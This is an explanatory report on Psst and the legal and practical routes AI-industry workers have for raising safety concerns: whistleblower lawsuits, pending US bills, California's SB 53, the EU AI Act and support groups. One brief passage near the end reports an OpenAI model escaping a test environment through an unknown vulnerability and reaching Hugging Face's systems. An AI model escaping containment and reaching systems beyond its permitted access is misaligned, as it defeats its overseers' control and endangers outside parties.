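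Meta says OSHA dismissed the complaint and found no retaliation, but according to the lawsuit, more than 180 days passed without a final decision. Both accounts may be right, because a worker can contest OSHA's first finding and can take the claim to federal court if the Labor Department takes too long to reach a final decision.

Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The act protects employees of listed companies from retaliation for reporting certain kinds of fraud or violations of SEC rules. Workers can bring these retaliation claims in open court even if they have signed an agreement to arbitrate them.

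On 23 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case but allowed Baig to try again. She found that he had given too few facts to show that he had reported violations of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules, or the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Kim's *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* (2026) adds that Baig's security reports did not relate to internal accounting controls.

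The judge ruled on whether Sarbanes-Oxley covered what Baig had reported, not on whether WhatsApp was insecure. The Daily Journal's *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed* (2026) describes the suit as concerning possible violations of the FTC order. So a worker who believes that his employer is breaking a regulator's order may still lose a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, which was written mainly to protect investors.

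By late October 2026, Baig had filed a fourth version of his complaint, and Meta had asked the judge to dismiss it permanently. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta argues that Baig has repeated theories the court already rejected and still hasn't shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about the reports he says the law protects.

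The second argument matters to anyone who wants to remain anonymous, because a worker who sues for retaliation generally has to show that the employer knew, or at least suspected, that they had reported something. If the worker stays anonymous, the employer has no reason to retaliate. But if the employer privately works out who made the report and retaliates, citing poor performance, the worker may struggle to prove the connection. Baig wrote to the chief executive under his own name, and Meta is still contesting what his managers knew.

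### The Knot and the militias

The Knot is a wedding website that sells advertising to florists, photographers and other suppliers. Three former employees accused it of cheating advertisers and creating a culture of fear, and Psst links to a headline about whether the company has a "fake brides" problem. This was another collective disclosure about possible fraud, which gives regulators a much clearer reason to act than most worries about AI. AIWI lists it among the team's past cases but does not explain what Psst did, how the company responded or what came of it.

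John Williams infiltrated American militias and described their inner workings in "The Militia and the Mole", which ProPublica published in January 2025. AIWI credits Psst with helping to protect him while he told his story. He acted alone, and his case falls outside Psst's usual focus on tech and government. He also faced a different kind of danger from most tech workers, since legal privilege and employment law offer little protection against an armed group.

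Psst has not attributed any of these four cases to a match in the Safe. The Microsoft and militia stories came out before the Safe opened, and Baig had already reported to the SEC by then. The three former employees of The Knot are the only group whose case might have involved a match, but neither Psst nor AIWI says it did.

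## Psst in the debate over how AI workers can warn the public

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him for life from criticising the company. This put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said employees could supply this information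 if confidentiality agreements didn't stop them. They also said ordinary whistleblower protections were little help because these "focus on illegal activity" and no regulation yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

They asked companies to commit to four things:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by taking away money a worker has already earned.
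2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last demand would require the most of employers. The signatories accepted that workers should start with an anonymous channel once an adequate one exists, but said workers should be free to go public until then. They did not say who would decide whether a channel was adequate.

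Companies have partly met the first demand. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, a guide to sources of legal funding, credits Kokotajlo, the letter and a complaint to the SEC with getting OpenAI and Anthropic to drop non-disparagement terms. The independent organisation in the second demand would resemble Psst, which opened the Safe seven months later without waiting for any company to agree.

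### New laws

Many campaigners want legislation because a company can withdraw a promise. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two Republicans as original co-sponsors (U.S. Congress, 2025).

The bill would protect workers who report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a breach of federal law in developing or deploying it. It would also protect reports that a company has failed to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. An engineer who knew of something dangerous but legal could therefore report it to a regulator and be protected. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call the bill the strongest proposal so far because of this last provision, and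 point out that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades. Koch works for AIWI, which campaigns for such laws.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also protect contractors and former staff, according to the bill tracker Legisletter. A worker who faced retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a jury trial if the department reached no decision within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, legal costs and double the lost pay. An arbitration agreement could not block the claim.

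But the bill protects only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor, so it wouldn't protect a Psst client who went to a newspaper. Workers would also still have to show that they were punished because of their report. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

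In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate committee that first received it, and nobody had added their name to it for 258 days, according to Legisletter. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which has a much better chance of passing. By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes some protection for whistleblowers. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026.

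Even groups that want strict AI regulation have not made whistleblower protection a condition of their support. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies set out the minimum they would accept from a federal law (ARI, 2026). They mentioned whistleblower protection only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

California already has a law, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. As El Touny (2026) explains in *Whistleblowing as a Shield*, it requires large AI developers to set up anonymous reporting channels and protects certain employees who use them or go to state or federal authorities. The protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer who discovers a danger while building a product may not qualify.

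SB 53 also protects safety warnings only when they concern a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, although it separately covers reports that a developer has broken the law's own rules. An earlier draft set the casualty figure at 100, according to AIWI's July newsletter, *INSIDE AI #16* (2025). The legislature lowered that threshold but also reduced the number of people who could benefit. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

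Congress could also override state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House proposal that, depending on its final wording, might suspend parts of SB 53.

Workers not covered by SB 53 may still have some protection. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support groups, cites section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers reports of any legal violation. The directory suggests that a lab that knowingly leaves out reasonable safeguards could be liable under existing computer-crime laws. That argument might work in some cases, but relying on it without a lawyer would be a considerable risk for a worker.

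The European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act, and this protection has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers only reports of breaches, but the act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a worker who knows that a company ignored a serious danger may well have a breach to report. The directive also protects some people who go public, for instance when the danger is imminent, which neither the US bill nor SB 53 does. However, most employees of the American labs work under US law and would get little from the directive.

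### Internal channels

A good internal channel could deal with a warning before anyone needed a whistleblower law. Managers can delay a launch the same day, and confidential information stays inside the company. According to El Touny, OpenAI told senators in July 2024 that it had introduced anonymous reporting, including a service called the Integrity Line.

Workers can't judge such a channel if they don't know who reads the reports or what happens next. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared leading companies' whistleblowing systems in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index and called on all AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI, then called OAISIS, contributed to the research and supported the call.

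Most whistleblowers seem to raise their concerns inside the company first. AIWI's newsletter cites an SEC report finding that about 75 per cent of the people who received its whistleblower awards in 2021 had done so. All six named whistleblowers in AIWI's case studies did the same. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google to explain Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, before he resigned.

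These cases show what can go wrong when a company receives complaints about itself. They can't show how often internal channels work, because a concern that a company resolves quietly never becomes a whistleblowing case. In AIWI's sixteen anonymous cases, there was no internal channel for the concern, or the channel was inadequate or part of the problem. Publishing a policy would not fix these failures, but workers and journalists could hold the company to it.

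### Speaking out by name

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026. He said he left partly because the people who develop AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported growing alarm after his statement. According to sources cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse), his resignation largely motivated a bipartisan safety bill under negotiation in the Senate.

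By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not manage to introduce a bill before the November elections.

Coxon acted alone, but workers can also dissent openly in large numbers. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to slow automated AI development. A company would find it hard to punish hundreds of signatories, so their numbers protected them without a matching system.

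Open dissent works best for opinions. A named researcher is easier to believe than an anonymous one, and anyone can say that the industry is moving too fast without revealing a secret. But disclosing that a particular model failed a particular test may break a confidentiality agreement. Someone who resigns also loses access to information about what happens next.

The consequences for whistleblowers vary more than campaigners sometimes suggest. El Touny writes that all the AI whistleblowers she profiles lost their jobs. But her list includes the right-to-warn signatories, one of whom was openly working at Google DeepMind when he signed. Another signatory, William Saunders, had left OpenAI and later joined Anthropic. Shane Jones still works at Microsoft after complaining to a regulator and the Senate about its image generator. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two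 legal cases and about £10,000, but AIWI says he remains unemployed.

### Psst's answer

Psst offers workers a way to pass on facts while keeping their jobs. Gibson told Jones that if nobody was going to regulate AI, "we're going to need insiders to tell us what's going on". Her approach doesn't require a new law or an employer's consent. Several people with similar concerns can also give a journalist or regulator a stronger account than one person could.

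Psst also wants new laws, and in June 2025 it joined 21 other organisations in urging the Senate committee to pass Grassley's bill. Such laws matter to its clients because Psst cannot stop an employer from retaliating. Its lawyers can help a client conceal their identity and, if that fails, find an employment lawyer, but what the client can then win depends on the law.

Staying anonymous may also be getting harder. According to AIWI, a disclosure in February 2026 revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with those records and identify employees who had seen the leaked information.

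Collective disclosure offers some protection against a search like this. If an article combines facts from three people, the company may find no single employee who had access to all of them. But it can also check who had access to each fact, and if only five people knew one of them, combining it with others does little to hide the person who supplied it.

### Fragments and silence

Psst's case for matching assumes that many insiders know only part of a story and that they keep it to themselves. Jones reported that tech companies increasingly divide information so that fewer employees can see a potential harm in full. That makes the first assumption plausible, but AIWI's cases give it only limited support.

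In August 2025, for example, insiders exposed a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with minors, so nobody had to piece the story together. The disclosure led to a Senate investigation, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. The following month, more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. The number of workers helped because so many had seen the same problem, rather than each knowing a different part of it.

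AIWI's collection would not include a story that nobody put together. Gibson's unverified account of the three Meta insiders is the clearest example of such a story.

The second assumption is also difficult to test. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously took AI concerns to journalists, and concluded that anonymous reporting far outpaced public disclosure. But AIWI selected its 22 cases from more than 70 and counted the right-to-warn signatories with Kokotajlo as one case, so the totals are a poor measure of how many people speak out. It also relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm them.

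The sixteen cases show that workers can reach the press without waiting for a match. Six involve OpenAI and five involve xAI, a concentration that is mildly encouraging for Psst's matching.

Movchan Agency measured silence more directly in a survey that *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82 per cent said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent fear of losing equity.

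The figure is weak evidence for Psst's argument. The question covers capability and accuracy as well as safety, so it counts someone who said nothing about an exaggerated product demonstration. A person who stays silent in a meeting may still raise the matter privately with a manager. How well the result represents AI workers generally depends on how many people the agency asked and how it found them. The reasons for staying silent are more useful than the number, because blacklisting and lost shares both fall on the individual who speaks, which fits Psst's account of the first-mover problem.

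### What employers could lose

AI companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information confidential. A rival that learned how a lab trains its models could save years of work. Even the right-to-warn signatories accepted that workers should protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

Some details are dangerous to publish. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public had an interest in knowing that this could happen, but publishing the method before anyone had fixed the flaw would have helped attackers copy it.

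Employers and workers may also disagree about whether a disclosure is a warning or a leak. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly sharing documents outside the company. He had warned that its security against foreign threats was "egregiously insufficient". A company worried about theft will naturally be strict about sharing documents, even with employees who have the same worry.

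Workers can also be honestly mistaken. An engineer may see a model fail a safety test and never learn that another team fixed the problem before release. This is a particular difficulty for Psst because it invites people to come forward with fragments of information. Matching deposits don't necessarily rule out a mistake, since two colleagues who heard the same false rumour could appear to confirm each other.

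Psst's lawyers can ask people how they know what they claim, but they may need technical help to judge the answers. AIWI acknowledges in its *Contact Hub* that most whistleblower support groups have no AI experts of their own, and it offers to bring some in.

These concerns are a good reason to get advice before publishing anything and to go to a regulator when the details are sensitive, but a much weaker reason to stay silent. Companies may still prefer narrower protections than campaigners want. By June 2026, BSA, a software trade association, had mentioned Grassley's bill in eight lobbying filings, though a filing doesn't show whether BSA wanted to stop the bill or amend it.

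### Where else a worker can go

Several other organisations help AI workers, and their services overlap with Psst's.

| Organisation | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Psst | Free legal and media advice, help with some costs, matching of similar reports | Limited money for outside lawyers |
| The Signals Network | Legal help, safe housing, mental health care, media support and money for outside lawyers | No matching |
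| LASST | Free legal advice and grants for legal costs in AI safety cases | US legal matters only; no money for living costs, security or mental health care |
| AIWI | Directory of support groups; Third Opinion, a service for putting questions to independent experts | Legal privilege does not cover its guidance on choosing a group |
| SecureDrop | Software that lets anonymous sources send material to journalists | No legal advice or money |

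Psst most closely resembles The Signals Network, where Gibson and Petras used to work. The older group has operated since 2017 and took on about 40 cases in a year, a third of them in tech, according to AIWI. Psst's distinctive service is matching, so a worker who already knows the whole story and needs somewhere safe to live has little reason to prefer Psst to The Signals Network.

LASST, which commercial litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, has a narrower purpose. Its fund can also help a whistleblower's relatives or a journalist, according to AIWI's *LASST* entry. That could matter if a company demands a reporter's records in court. AIWI estimates that legal fees in a retaliation case commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000. Two cases at the top of that range would cost as much as Psst's entire $400,000 grant, so it makes sense for Psst to share the cost of a case with a fund like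 LASST.

AIWI's Third Opinion is for an earlier stage, when a worker isn't sure whether there is a problem. They can ask an expert a general question without disclosing confidential information. SecureDrop, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation runs, is better suited to someone who has already decided to contact a newsroom and doesn't need a lawyer to arrange it.

None of Psst's four best-known cases comes from a frontier AI lab such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The closest is the Microsoft case, which was about the sale of AI to oil companies, not the safety of a model. Attaullah Baig worked for Meta, which develops AI, but his complaint was about security at WhatsApp. Psst may have advised people at the frontier labs confidentially, since most of its clients want to stay anonymous.
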